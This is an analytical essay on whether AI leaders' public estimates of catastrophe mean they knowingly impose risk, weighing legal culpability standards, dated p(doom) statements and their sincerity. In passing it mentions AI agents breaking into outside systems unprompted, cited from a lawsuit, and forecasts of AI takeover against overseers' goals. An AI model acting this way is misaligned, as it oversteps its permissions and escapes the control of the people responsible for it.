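# Do AI leaders' public estimates of catastrophe show that they knowingly impose risk?

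## What does it mean to impose a risk knowingly?

Some of the people who run and staff frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, say publicly that AI might cause a catastrophe or human extinction, yet the companies have kept building it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Taking control* (2023) records that the chief executives of the three main AI companies signed it. Some leaders also estimate the probability of such an outcome. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists the estimate of Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, as 10 to 25 percent.

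Critics take AI leaders' public estimates of catastrophe as admissions that they are knowingly endangering everybody else. Sceptics consider the estimates hedged, loose or self-serving. The two groups disagree about the leaders and also about the word "knowingly", which people use in at least two senses.

A driver with three passengers can take either the slow main road or a shortcut over a damaged bridge. The driver says aloud that the shortcut has a one-in-ten chance of killing the passengers, then takes it, and everyone arrives unharmed. Most people would say the driver did something wrong, but a careful listener would first ask whether the one-in-ten figure came from an engineer's report or a feeling, whether the driver was joking, whether the passengers could have got out, and whether one of them was bleeding badly and the hospital was across the bridge. Each of these questions has a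 counterpart in the dispute about AI.

### Risk, credence and p(doom)

Imposing a risk on people means exposing them to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm happens. The driver imposed a risk on the passengers by turning onto the bridge, even though they arrived safely.

Philosophers disagree about what the passengers can complain of afterwards. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (Smith 2024) reports that many philosophers accept a right not to be put at risk, in addition to the right not to be harmed. Stephen Perry argues that imposing a risk of physical harm is not itself a form of harm. The two positions are compatible, since one person can wrong another without harming them. For example, a trespasser who walks through an empty house and disturbs nothing wrongs the owner but does not harm them.

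A right against all risk imposition would forbid nearly everything, including making toast, which puts the neighbours at a slight risk of fire. Any sensible complaint must therefore be about the size of the risk, the reasons for running it, or the lack of agreement from the people exposed to it. Even the size is hard to determine. Perry denies that ordinary facts or scientific knowledge can determine it on their own, and Smith distinguishes two ideas of risk, one based on how probable the harm is and the other on how abnormal it would be.

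A credence is how strongly a person believes something, expressed as a probability. The driver's one in ten is a credence of 0.1, and the bridge may be much safer or much more dangerous than that. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* describes a similar contrast in studies of risk perception, where researchers compare the "subjective risk" that people report with an "objective risk", though it treats this picture as too simple. An inspector could supply the objective figure for a bridge, but nobody can do so for AI. According to Axios, there is no scientific way to determine the odds, so the public has only people's credences.

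Insiders call their estimates p(doom), an informal name for a person's probability that AI causes a catastrophe. People differ on what counts as a catastrophe. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defines the term as the probability of human extinction, while Axios notes that some people include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Estimates also cover different periods, and the period can change when someone restates an estimate. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in a September 2026 post that the chance was above 10 percent "within the next decade". Shendruk quotes the post correctly but a few lines later restates it as a chance of destruction by 2030, less than half as long a period.

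### Four states of mind

Criminal lawyers have had to define states of mind more exactly than ordinary speakers do. In the United States, their usual standard is the Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, adopted in 1962. The Code is not law by itself, and its section on culpability is written mainly for legislatures, as H2O's *MPC culpability definitions* explains. The section was meant to replace words with no fixed meaning, such as "maliciously", with four defined terms. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022) identifies section 2.02 as the central provision and credits this part of the Code with more influence on American criminal law than any other.

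The four terms, from most to least culpable, are purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The examples below involve drivers, and the first three come from *Borden v. United States*, a 2021 case in which the U.S. Supreme Court decided whether a reckless crime can count as a "violent felony".

- Purpose: the person wants the result. A driver steers straight at a hated neighbour in order to hit him.
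- Knowledge: the person is practically certain that the result will follow, and may not want it at all. A getaway driver sees a pedestrian in the way and drives on. A clear road would have suited the driver better.
- Recklessness: the person is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and disregards it, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would act. A driver goes through a neighbourhood at 80 miles per hour and hits a child.
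- Negligence: the person is unaware of such a risk but should have noticed it. A driver has never had the brakes checked, and it has not crossed the driver's mind that they might fail.

Recklessness differs from negligence in that the person is aware of the risk. Knowledge differs from recklessness mainly in how likely the person thinks the harm is. The *Model Penal Code* puts no percentage on the "practically certain" harm that knowledge requires or the "substantial" risk that recklessness requires. Simons (2014), in *Punishment and Blame for Culpable Indifference*, describes knowledge a little more loosely, as a belief that one will cause a harm or is very likely to, but even "very likely" is far above one in ten.

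The driver on the bridge did not act with purpose and did not know that anyone would die, since a driver who sincerely says "one in ten" expects to arrive. The driver was not merely negligent either, having noticed the danger and announced it. That leaves recklessness, which may or may not fit. Hawaii's penal code follows the Model Penal Code, and the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* describes recklessness as the conscious disregard of a known risk. It adds that not every such disregard should be punishable, and calls precision about which risks count "impossible". If the bleeding passenger is in the car, the bridge and the driver's estimate are the same, but the risk may be justified, and if it is, the driver is not reckless.

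### Knowing a harm and knowing a risk

Public debate often fails to distinguish knowledge from recklessness. When a group of nonprofits sued five AI developers in November 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) summarized the suit as accusing the companies of "knowingly building technology that poses catastrophic risks". This wording implies that the companies know what they are building and know that it is risky, but not that they know a catastrophe will come. A reader can easily apply "knowingly" to the catastrophe as well, and take the companies to be accused of knowingly bringing about the end of the world. Hardly anyone who runs an AI company has said anything to support that accusation.

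The slip is easy to make because a danger feels like a present fact about the bridge, and people do know present facts. Under the Code, a person knows that a fact exists if they are aware of a high probability that it does, unless they actually believe that it doesn't. But to know that a result will follow, they must be aware that it is practically certain. For example, a driver can know that the road is icy without knowing that the car will skid.

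In *How Important Is Reality?*, Colb (2012) discusses a finding that jurors also struggle to tell recklessness from knowledge. Colb attributes this partly to the definitions. Neither is a "pure" state of mind, because each combines awareness with some likelihood of harm. "They knew what could happen" is true of both the getaway driver and the speeding driver.

When a risk is repeated often enough, someone who knows of the risk can also know that harm will result. Suppose a manufacturer sells a million cars and knows that one in ten thousand has a steering fault that will cause a crash. The expected number of crashes is 1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100, and the chance of no crash is effectively zero. The manufacturer can be practically certain that there will be victims, even though it cannot name them. Extinction can happen at most once, so there are no repeated cases to make the harm practically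 certain. Someone with a credence of 0.25 in extinction has a credence of 0.75 that it will not occur.

*Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, complaining that governments allow private companies to play "Russian roulette with every human being on earth". The comparison illustrates the difference between knowing the chance of harm and knowing whether it will happen. With one round in six chambers, the player knows the chance is about 17 percent, which is within Amodei's range, but doesn't know whether the gun will fire. The comparison makes the AI estimates seem more exact than they are, because they can't be checked by counting the chambers of a revolver.

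Saying that AI leaders knew only of a risk is still a serious accusation, because how much is at stake is separate from their state of mind. On the Code's scale, someone who breaks a window on purpose has a more culpable attitude to the result than someone who exposes eight billion others to what they know is a one-in-ten chance of death, but few people would consider breaking the window worse.

### The charge, premise by premise

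The left-wing magazine Current Affairs makes the moral accusation against AI leaders in the headline of an essay, *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*. Some of the criticism comes from inside the industry. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) covers the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that companies had not absorbed the stakes of their rush towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the November lawsuit, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the Irreplaceable Education Fund sues Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California law. The complaint opens with incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems with no human directing them, so the plaintiffs are not relying on the leaders' words alone.

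Stripped of these settings, the argument runs as follows.

1. The leaders believe that AI carries a substantial risk of catastrophe.
2. They have said so in public.
3. Their own work adds to that risk.
4. The people who bear the risk did not agree to it.
5. No adequate justification for imposing it exists.
6. Therefore the leaders impose the risk knowingly or recklessly.

Premise 2, the public statement, is evidence for premise 1, which outsiders have few other ways to check. The conclusion does not depend on the statement, because a leader who held the same belief and kept quiet would impose the same risk.

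The conclusion also contains two claims of different strength. The claim that the leaders knowingly impose a risk, in the everyday sense, requires only premises 1 and 3, plus the assumption that they realize their own work contributes to it. That assumption is needed because a person can think AI is very dangerous and still think their own company makes it less so. The claim that the leaders are reckless requires premise 5 as well, and lack of agreement bears on whether a justification is adequate. None of the premises would show knowledge in the Code's sense, which requires awareness that a catastrophe is practically certain.

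### The rival reading

On the rival reading, the statements are rhetoric and reveal little about what the speakers believe. Its supporters can accept premise 2 as a matter of record, but they dispute premise 1 by denying that the words are good evidence of the belief. They would argue that the driver said "one in ten" to sound worldly or to make the passengers admire the driving.

*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that warnings of extinction can also advertise the technology's power. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) goes further, arguing that the real message of such warnings is that the insiders' work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Only Seymour's stronger claim threatens premise 1, because a warning that helps sales may still be sincere.

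Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation Chivers covered, denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt. In a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press. This is one former employee's testimony about colleagues, and it is better evidence of the general mood at two companies than of what any particular chief executive believes.

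Two further objections sound similar but target other parts of the argument. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI hype, grants that Coxon's posts help show what people at OpenAI and Anthropic are thinking, but denies that the extinction scenario is one to worry about (Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*). If Marcus is right, the leaders are sincere and mistaken, so premise 1 still holds. Premise 3 becomes doubtful, because there is little or no extinction risk for their work to add to. Shendruk objects that no data support the percentages. If so, the leaders' beliefs may be sincere but have too little basis to count as awareness.

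### What each premise depends on

Premise 2 is less simple than it looks because it depends on each speaker's exact words and the event they had in mind. A 10 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of things going badly are different claims. Testing premise 1 means asking whether the speakers mean what they say, and whether a guess, even a sincere one, can count as awareness of a risk.

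Even if premise 1 holds, it is unclear what it contributes to the conclusion. The leaders' belief in the danger might be what makes their conduct wrong. Alternatively, the lack of agreement and justification in premises 4 and 5 might be enough to make it wrong, and the belief would only add to their blame. One reply is that someone else would build the technology anyway. This counts against premise 3 if one company's withdrawal would leave the total risk unchanged, and against premise 5 if staying in the race is the lesser evil. Russell offers the companies a version of this reply when he accuses them, saying that each chief executive wants to disarm but cannot do so unilaterally.

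The legal tests for knowledge and recklessness apply to the step from premises 1, 3 and 5 to the conclusion, which depends on what words like "substantial" mean. In court, premise 2 is a matter of evidence, and judges must decide how a plaintiff may use a defendant's own words. The use of premise 2 also raises the question of whether open warnings should count against the people who give them, because a rule that punishes candour gives other executives a reason to say nothing. What the statements prove depends on how far premise 2 supports premise 1, and on how much of the argument rests on premises 3, 4 and 5, which nobody can establish by quoting a chief executive's p(doom).

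## What have AI leaders said, and what were they talking about?

Premise 2, that the leaders have publicly called AI a substantial risk, should be the easiest to check. Some have said almost exactly that, while others said something weaker, and reporters often changed the leaders' wording.

### The 2023 extinction statement

The extinction statement that the Center for AI Safety published on 30 May 2023 has the most famous signatures of any of these documents, but it contains no probability estimate. Its main claim, in a text of 22 words, is that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority".

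The signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic, along with senior scientists from all three companies and two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Many other signatories, including a US congressman, professors of climate science and Bill Gates, do not build frontier systems. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel prize, also signed, having left Google that same month. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), staff verified the signatures by email or personal contact, and no leader of Meta had signed.

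Signing commits a person to believing that AI might cause human extinction and that reducing the risk should be a high global priority, but not that extinction is likely. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could sign in good faith, because with eight billion people alive, that amounts to eight million expected deaths. The comparison with nuclear war is also about priority, not the size of the risk. The Center blurred this distinction in its press release headline, which put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", but the signatories signed the statement, not the headline.

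The sentence doesn't specify when or how extinction might happen, or who would be at fault. A signatory may have been worried about terrorists, a foreign government or a careless competitor. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, wanted this vagueness. He told the New York Times that the text was kept short to unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks and remedies (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*).

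The 2023 extinction statement is not an admission of wrongdoing, because it does not mention the signatories' own companies, and a person can ask the world to reduce a danger without admitting to having caused it. But signatories can't easily claim later that they had never considered the possibility of extinction. Hendrycks also described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such concerns only in private. If so, some of them held these concerns before anyone asked them to sign.

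### Two early remarks

Two of the signatories had written or spoken about extinction long before they signed. *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes both. It is an online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues against building superintelligence.

In a 2011 interview, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the probability of human extinction "within a year of something like human-level AI" at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". The upper figure is ten times the lower, so his answer is closer to "I don't know" than to an estimate. Because the year he meant starts when human-level AI arrives, his range doesn't give the risk for any particular calendar year.

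Altman wrote in a 2015 blog post, shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The word "probably" applies to the ranking, and the greatest threat could still be small. The same year, he remarked flippantly that AI would probably end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. That remark does put a likelihood on the event itself, though it is less clear that he meant it.

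### Amodei, Musk and Hinton

Amodei gave his best-known figure on 17 September 2025. Axios' *Amodei on AI* reports that Jim VandeHei, the outlet's chief executive, asked him on stage for his p(doom). Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well".

Axios defined p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei's answer was looser, and he did not list what he included. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* lists risks from threats to societal systems to badly misused AI, but the list is the reporter's. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes an interview that is a better guide. In it, Amodei gave a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". That would include extinction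 and presumably also a disaster that left billions of survivors.

The two percentages also add up to 100, which excludes a future that is merely disappointing. Either Amodei was using "badly" and "well" very broadly, or he was giving round numbers on stage.

Amodei returned to his employment forecast in the same conversation, according to Axios' *Washington's next big debate* (2025). He had warned earlier that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. That figure is a share of jobs, not a probability, so it doesn't belong in a list of p(doom) figures. He didn't make clear on stage whether mass unemployment alone would count towards the 25 percent.

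Musk has given roughly the same probability for different events. In October 2024, when he was raising billions of dollars for his AI company, he told a conference in Riyadh that AI would most likely be great but that there was a 10 to 20 percent chance "that it goes bad", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in Fortune. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz asked him about annihilation, and he answered "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent", within five to ten years. The Spectator's *Elon Musk’s AI predictions should terrify us* paraphrases the question as one about "killer robots" and doesn't give Cruz's exact words. Later that year, in an interview that Gigafact's *Elon Musk* transcribes, he gave an 80 to 90 percent chance of an "awesome" future and a 10 percent chance of a "situation like Terminator". A careful forecaster would give different numbers for "goes bad" and "kills everyone", since many bad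 outcomes leave people alive, so Musk's figure looks more like a general level of worry than an estimate for a specific event.

Reporters describe Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent differently. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* gives it as the chance of human extinction, whereas Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, gives it as the chance of an "AI-driven catastrophe". Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". He no longer works for a company that builds frontier systems, so his estimate isn't an admission about his own conduct.

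### The Coxon and Hubinger episode

The most useful statements on whether AI companies knowingly impose risk come from employees below the leadership. Coxon, 27, had worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026, in a post that had over 150 million views when Fortune (2026) reported on it.

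Coxon claimed only that his colleagues believed AI "could" kill everyone, and he put no probability on it. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he did not call the companies' safety work fake. He complained that the work could not withstand the pressure of the race, that researchers saw the hazard and carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his equity vested (*Scoop*, 2026), which makes it harder to read the post as an attempt to raise Anthropic's valuation.

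Hubinger replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He used "we" when he wrote that people at Anthropic earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, and "I personally" when he gave the figure of more than 10 percent. Coverage tended to merge the two claims, but he attributed only the first to his colleagues. The Next Web similarly describes the figure as a personal estimate, not a company forecast.

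Hubinger then said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, which means making such a system reliably pursue the goals people intend. He added that the company was "not clearly on track to" have one. The Next Web quotes this accurately but then paraphrases it as not being on a path to a solution, which drops "clearly" and turns his doubt into a statement that the company is failing.

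Other Anthropic researchers agreed in public. Lichtenberg reports that Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. If Marks is right, chief executives may be more worried than they say in public, but his claim is an impression rather than a survey finding.

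Cal Newport, a computer scientist who doubts that the current kind of AI agent can become superintelligent, was appalled. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he says the employees declared that they have "no interest in stopping", but neither of the posts he quotes contains such a declaration. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, had signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. One can still think these people ought to stop on their own, but at least some of them had asked for help in slowing down.

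Hubinger's post is still the strongest single piece of evidence for premise 2, because he was a senior employee at the time and stated the event, the period and a minimum probability in writing.

### Christiano's several numbers

Paul Christiano once led alignment work at OpenAI. On 9 September 2026, the day of Hubinger's post, he announced that he was joining the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. According to the foundation, he sits on its safety committee and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. He helps oversee a frontier lab but does not build its models.

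In a footnote to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He added that the numbers express his subjective beliefs and roughly how big he thinks the problem is, and that they aren't based on a precise model. He described death as a possible further consequence, writing that "most people could die" if people permanently lose control of a superintelligence.

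In November he told a lecture audience in Toronto that an AI accident was the most likely reason most of them would die, Gibbs (2026) reported in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. This is another ranking, and the most likely cause of death can have a probability well under 50 percent because heart disease, cancer and all other causes make up the rest.

*OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes two estimates that Christiano gave in the same lecture. He put the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He also gave a "maybe 20 percent" chance that, within a year, a broader event occurs in which AI systems acting against their overseers' goals stop people from living normally, because they are dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage.

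Wilkins opens the article by suggesting that a coin toss may be the *best* odds of avoiding a takeover "over the next year or so". Christiano had given coin-flip odds for the most dangerous path. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) keeps that condition and gives the period as three years.

A few days later, Christiano said on a podcast that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He thought the risk would be significantly higher than 10 percent if developers raced ahead without precautions, and he stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

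On the podcast, Constantin was choosing between two orders of magnitude, 1 percent and 10 percent. Measured by ratios, anything above about 3 percent is closer to 10 than to 1, so he could have given the same answer if he still believed 4 percent. His estimate may therefore not have risen from 4 to 10 percent in ten weeks, although he does list developments that changed his view, including hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month.

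### The statements side by side

The table puts the statements in order of date. "None" means that the speaker's words, as published, contain nothing of that kind.

| Speaker and role at the time | Builds frontier AI? | Date | Event | Time span | Conditions | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, DeepMind co-founder | Yes | 2011 | Human extinction | Within a year of human-level AI | Human-level AI arrives | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" |
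| Altman, about to co-found OpenAI | Not yet | 2015 | Threat to humanity's existence | None | None | None |
| Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and others, 2023 extinction statement | These three, yes; many others, no | May 2023 | Human extinction | None | None | None |
| Musk, head of xAI | Yes | October 2024 | AI "goes bad" | None | None | 10–20% |
| Musk, head of xAI | Yes | 2025 | Annihilation | Five to ten years | None | 10–20% |
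| Amodei, head of Anthropic | Yes | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None | None | 25% |
| Hinton, emeritus professor | No, left Google in 2023 | In press reports of September 2026 | Extinction or catastrophe, depending on the report | None in those reports | None in those reports | 10–20% |
| Coxon, resigning from Anthropic | Until then | 8 September 2026 | AI kills everyone | By the end of the decade | None | None |
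| Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | Yes | 9 September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None | Above 10% |
| Christiano, joining the OpenAI Foundation board | No, oversees | 9 September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | One year; three years | None | 4%; 15% |
| Turner, former Google DeepMind researcher | Formerly at a frontier lab | 23 October 2026 | AI kills humanity | Ten years | "Depends on what we do next" | One in three |
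| Christiano, OpenAI Foundation board | No, oversees | November 2026, lecture | AI takeover | Three years | Labs take the fastest path | About 50% |
| Christiano, OpenAI Foundation board | No, oversees | November 2026, lecture | Death, enslavement or collateral damage | One year | None | "Maybe 20 percent" |
| Christiano, OpenAI Foundation board | No, oversees | November 2026, podcast | AI takeover | One year | None | Nearer 10% than 1% |

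Alex Turner gave his estimate at a summit in New Delhi, where he urged companies to slow their largest training runs, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026).

### Why the numbers cannot be compared as they stand

Amodei's 25 percent, Hubinger's 10 percent and Christiano's 4 percent refer to different events over different periods, and Hubinger's figure is only a minimum, so their average of 13 percent is not the probability of any particular event.

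Differences in period are the easiest to adjust for. Suppose the risk is the same every year, and call it *r*. The chance of getting through ten years safely is then (1 − *r*)^10. If the risk over the whole decade is 10 percent, this must equal 0.9, so

*r* = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105,

or about 1.05 percent a year. The answer is slightly more than 1 percent because each later year's risk applies only if the earlier years have gone well.

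The same sum can bring together estimates that look far apart. Turner's one in three over ten years works out at 1 − (2/3)^(1/10), or about 4 percent a year. Christiano's September figure for the next year was also 4 percent. A newspaper could report the first as eight times as alarming as the second, although the yearly rates are nearly identical. (Turner was talking about the death of humanity and Christiano about loss of control, so Turner is still the more pessimistic of the two.)

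Musk's answer to Cruz shows how much an imprecise time period matters. His words fit both a 10 percent chance over ten years, which is about 1 percent a year, and a 20 percent chance over five years, which is about 4.4 percent a year.

The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful, and Christiano's own numbers are inconsistent with it. A steady 4 percent a year would come to about 11.5 percent over three years. He gave 15 percent, which requires about 5.9 percent in each of the second and third years. Most people who worry about superintelligence expect the danger to concentrate around the time someone builds it, so for them a yearly average hides the period of greatest risk.

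Conditional estimates need a different adjustment. Legg's range assumes that human-level AI has arrived, so the overall risk is his range multiplied by the chance of arrival. If that chance is 50 percent over some period, Legg's 5 to 50 percent becomes 2.5 to 25 percent. Dividing an overall risk by the chance of the condition gives the conditional risk. On the podcast, Christiano gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, an overall risk of 10 percent implies a risk of about 30 percent once superintelligence exists. This makes a large difference to an accusation of risk imposition, because the conditional figure applies to a decision to build such a system.

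Arithmetic can't make estimates of different events comparable. Extinction is one kind of catastrophe, so a consistent person can't think it more likely than catastrophe, but can think it much less likely. Amodei could consistently believe in a 25 percent chance of things going very badly and a 2 percent chance of extinction. A critic who writes that he sees a one-in-four chance of human extinction is attributing to him a claim he did not make. So is a defender who replies that he meant only social disruption, since "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" is hard to square with anything so mild.

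### Leaders who give no number, or reject the premise

Several prominent AI leaders have avoided giving percentages. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said on a podcast in 2025 that he was optimistic about p(doom) scenarios but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", according to Axios. These views are consistent if he expects people to respond to the danger in time. Lila Ibrahim signed the 2023 extinction statement as Google DeepMind's chief operating officer. When Fortune (2026) interviewed her, she was still cautious about giving an exact percentage, though she said that "a lot of things" could go wrong. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on the safety of human-level AI presents a research agenda for addressing severe harm to humanity but does not forecast its likelihood.

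Not giving a number is weak evidence of low concern, because people can have other reasons for staying silent. The essay *Varieties of Doom* explains that its author refuses to give a p(doom) in public because an opponent can use any substantial figure to portray the speaker as a maniac playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives, before the speaker has time to explain the several layers of what "doom" means. Lawyers could presumably give chief executives the same warning.

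Yann LeCun, by contrast, disputes the danger. He led Meta's AI research in May 2023 and had not signed the extinction statement when Roose reported on it. He later founded AMI Labs. According to Axios, he considers any estimate of p(doom) a wild guess but thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". That still allows some risk, but his statements don't show that he knowingly endangers everyone. If his work is dangerous, critics would have to accuse him of negligence for failing to notice.

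## Do the speakers mean what they say?

Premise 1 depends on whether a chief executive who puts the chance of disaster at 25 percent is stating a sincere belief or is selling something, lobbying or showing off.

### Six readings of the same words

People who work with the leaders, or report on them closely, mostly think they are sincere. Coxon and Marks said so of their colleagues. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reports that Axios journalists had talked for months with dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who sounded "increasingly spooked and concerned". David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian parliamentarians that the story that the warnings are a corporate PR stunt is "demonstrably false", because people in the field were worrying about extinction decades ago. He conceded, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that chief executives may sometimes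 exaggerate to promote a product. The history Krueger cites shows that the companies did not invent the worry, but they could still use it to promote themselves.

A percentage can also mean "I don't know, and it might be terrible". Hinton and Christiano describe their own figures in roughly these terms. A former head of OpenAI's superintelligence alignment team put his p(doom) at "more than 10 percent and less than 90 percent", a range that rules out very little. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It*, are less charitable. To them, "20 percent" sounds like something a first-time bridge contractor would say if they couldn't deny some risk but didn't want to worry anyone. On that reading, the speaker's real fear, if they ever worked it out, might be larger than the number suggests.

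Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the 2023 extinction statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm", according to PopSci's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The best argument for reading the warnings as marketing is that a machine able to end the world must also be able to do almost anything a customer wants. Baker also thinks the warnings distract regulators from present harms, such as exploited labour. Douglas Rushkoff, a media theorist, said the signatories were in effect shouting "hold me back!" and called it bluffing. But he did not take most of them for cynics, telling PopSci, "They mean well. Most of them."

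Axios reports that other critics, whom it does not name, see the warnings as a bid for regulation that would favour the dominant companies. Senator Ted Cruz and JD Vance have made versions of this argument, which relies on fixed costs being harder for small companies to bear. If compulsory testing costs every developer $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $2 billion spends 1 percent of it on testing, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million spends all of it. A large company could therefore profit from frightening legislators into strict rules.

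Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a more personal motive, the desire for standing among peers. An executive whose friends take the danger seriously would look stupid for dismissing it and can look visionary by announcing it. Finally, the speaker may be joking. This is a real possibility for Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably end the world, but nobody reads Amodei's or Hubinger's figures that way.

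Several of these can be true of one person. Someone may fear AI, enjoy being known for that fear, and notice that the reputation helps with fundraising.

### What a fair test looks like

A good test of sincerity is one that an insincere speaker would probably fail. Suppose a sceptic thinks an executive is equally likely to be sincere or strategic. If 90 percent of sincere executives and 60 percent of strategic ones would sign a public warning, a signature raises the probability of sincerity from 50 to 60 percent. Now suppose the sceptic is equally unsure about an employee, and that 10 percent of sincere employees but only 1 percent of strategic ones would resign and give up valuable shares. A resignation raises the probability to about 91 percent. These percentages are invented, but they show why a statement that requires little sacrifice should persuade a sceptic much less than an act that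 requires a large one, even though most sincere people never perform the act.

### Before there was a product

Three leaders expressed the worry before they had an AI product to sell. In 2011, Legg gave his range for extinction, a year after co-founding DeepMind and years before the company sold anything. Musk compared AI development to "summoning the demon" in 2014 (quoted by the Irreplaceable Education Fund), but didn't start xAI until 2023. Altman published his blog post in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, and within days he published a second post calling on governments to regulate superhuman machine intelligence.

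This counts against the theory that the industry made up the danger to sell chatbots, but it counts less against the theory that the motive was funding. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that in 2015 a talented executive could attract "a few tens of millions of dollars" by calling AI a world-ending issue in front of donors who believed it more sincerely. They cite no documents, but their suspicion shows that someone without a product to sell may still have a reason to impress donors.

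Amodei's early record is harder to use as evidence. While at Google in 2016, he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda on accidents in machine learning, so he was clearly interested in safety before he had a company. But *Concrete Problems* argues that one can discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios, so it does not show that he expected a catastrophe.

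### Across years and audiences

Musk and Amodei have been fairly consistent. Musk spoke of demons in 2014 and "civilization destruction" in 2023, and his percentages barely moved between 2024 and 2025. Amodei gave a range of 10 to 25 percent in 2023 and a figure of 25 percent in 2025. His emphasis has changed more than his estimate. In 2024 he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay about how well things could go. *The Adolescence of Technology* describes that essay as a picture of a civilization that had already dealt with the risks, then turns to the risks themselves.

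Anthropic's staff were gloomy long before the company began preparing to sell shares. Kevin Roose of the New York Times visited in 2023 and found that "dread was a dominant theme", in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. Roose felt like a restaurant critic visiting a kitchen where the staff would talk only about food poisoning. The staff were talking to a reporter, though, so they may have rehearsed what they said.

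Altman does much worse on this test. In November 2023, six months after signing the extinction statement, he told an interviewer, "I actually don’t think we’re all going to go extinct." His 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* didn't mention extinction, and the only downside it specified was disruption to jobs. By September 2026 he and other OpenAI leaders were saying, in Axios's paraphrase, that AI was entering a scary and uncontrollable phase.

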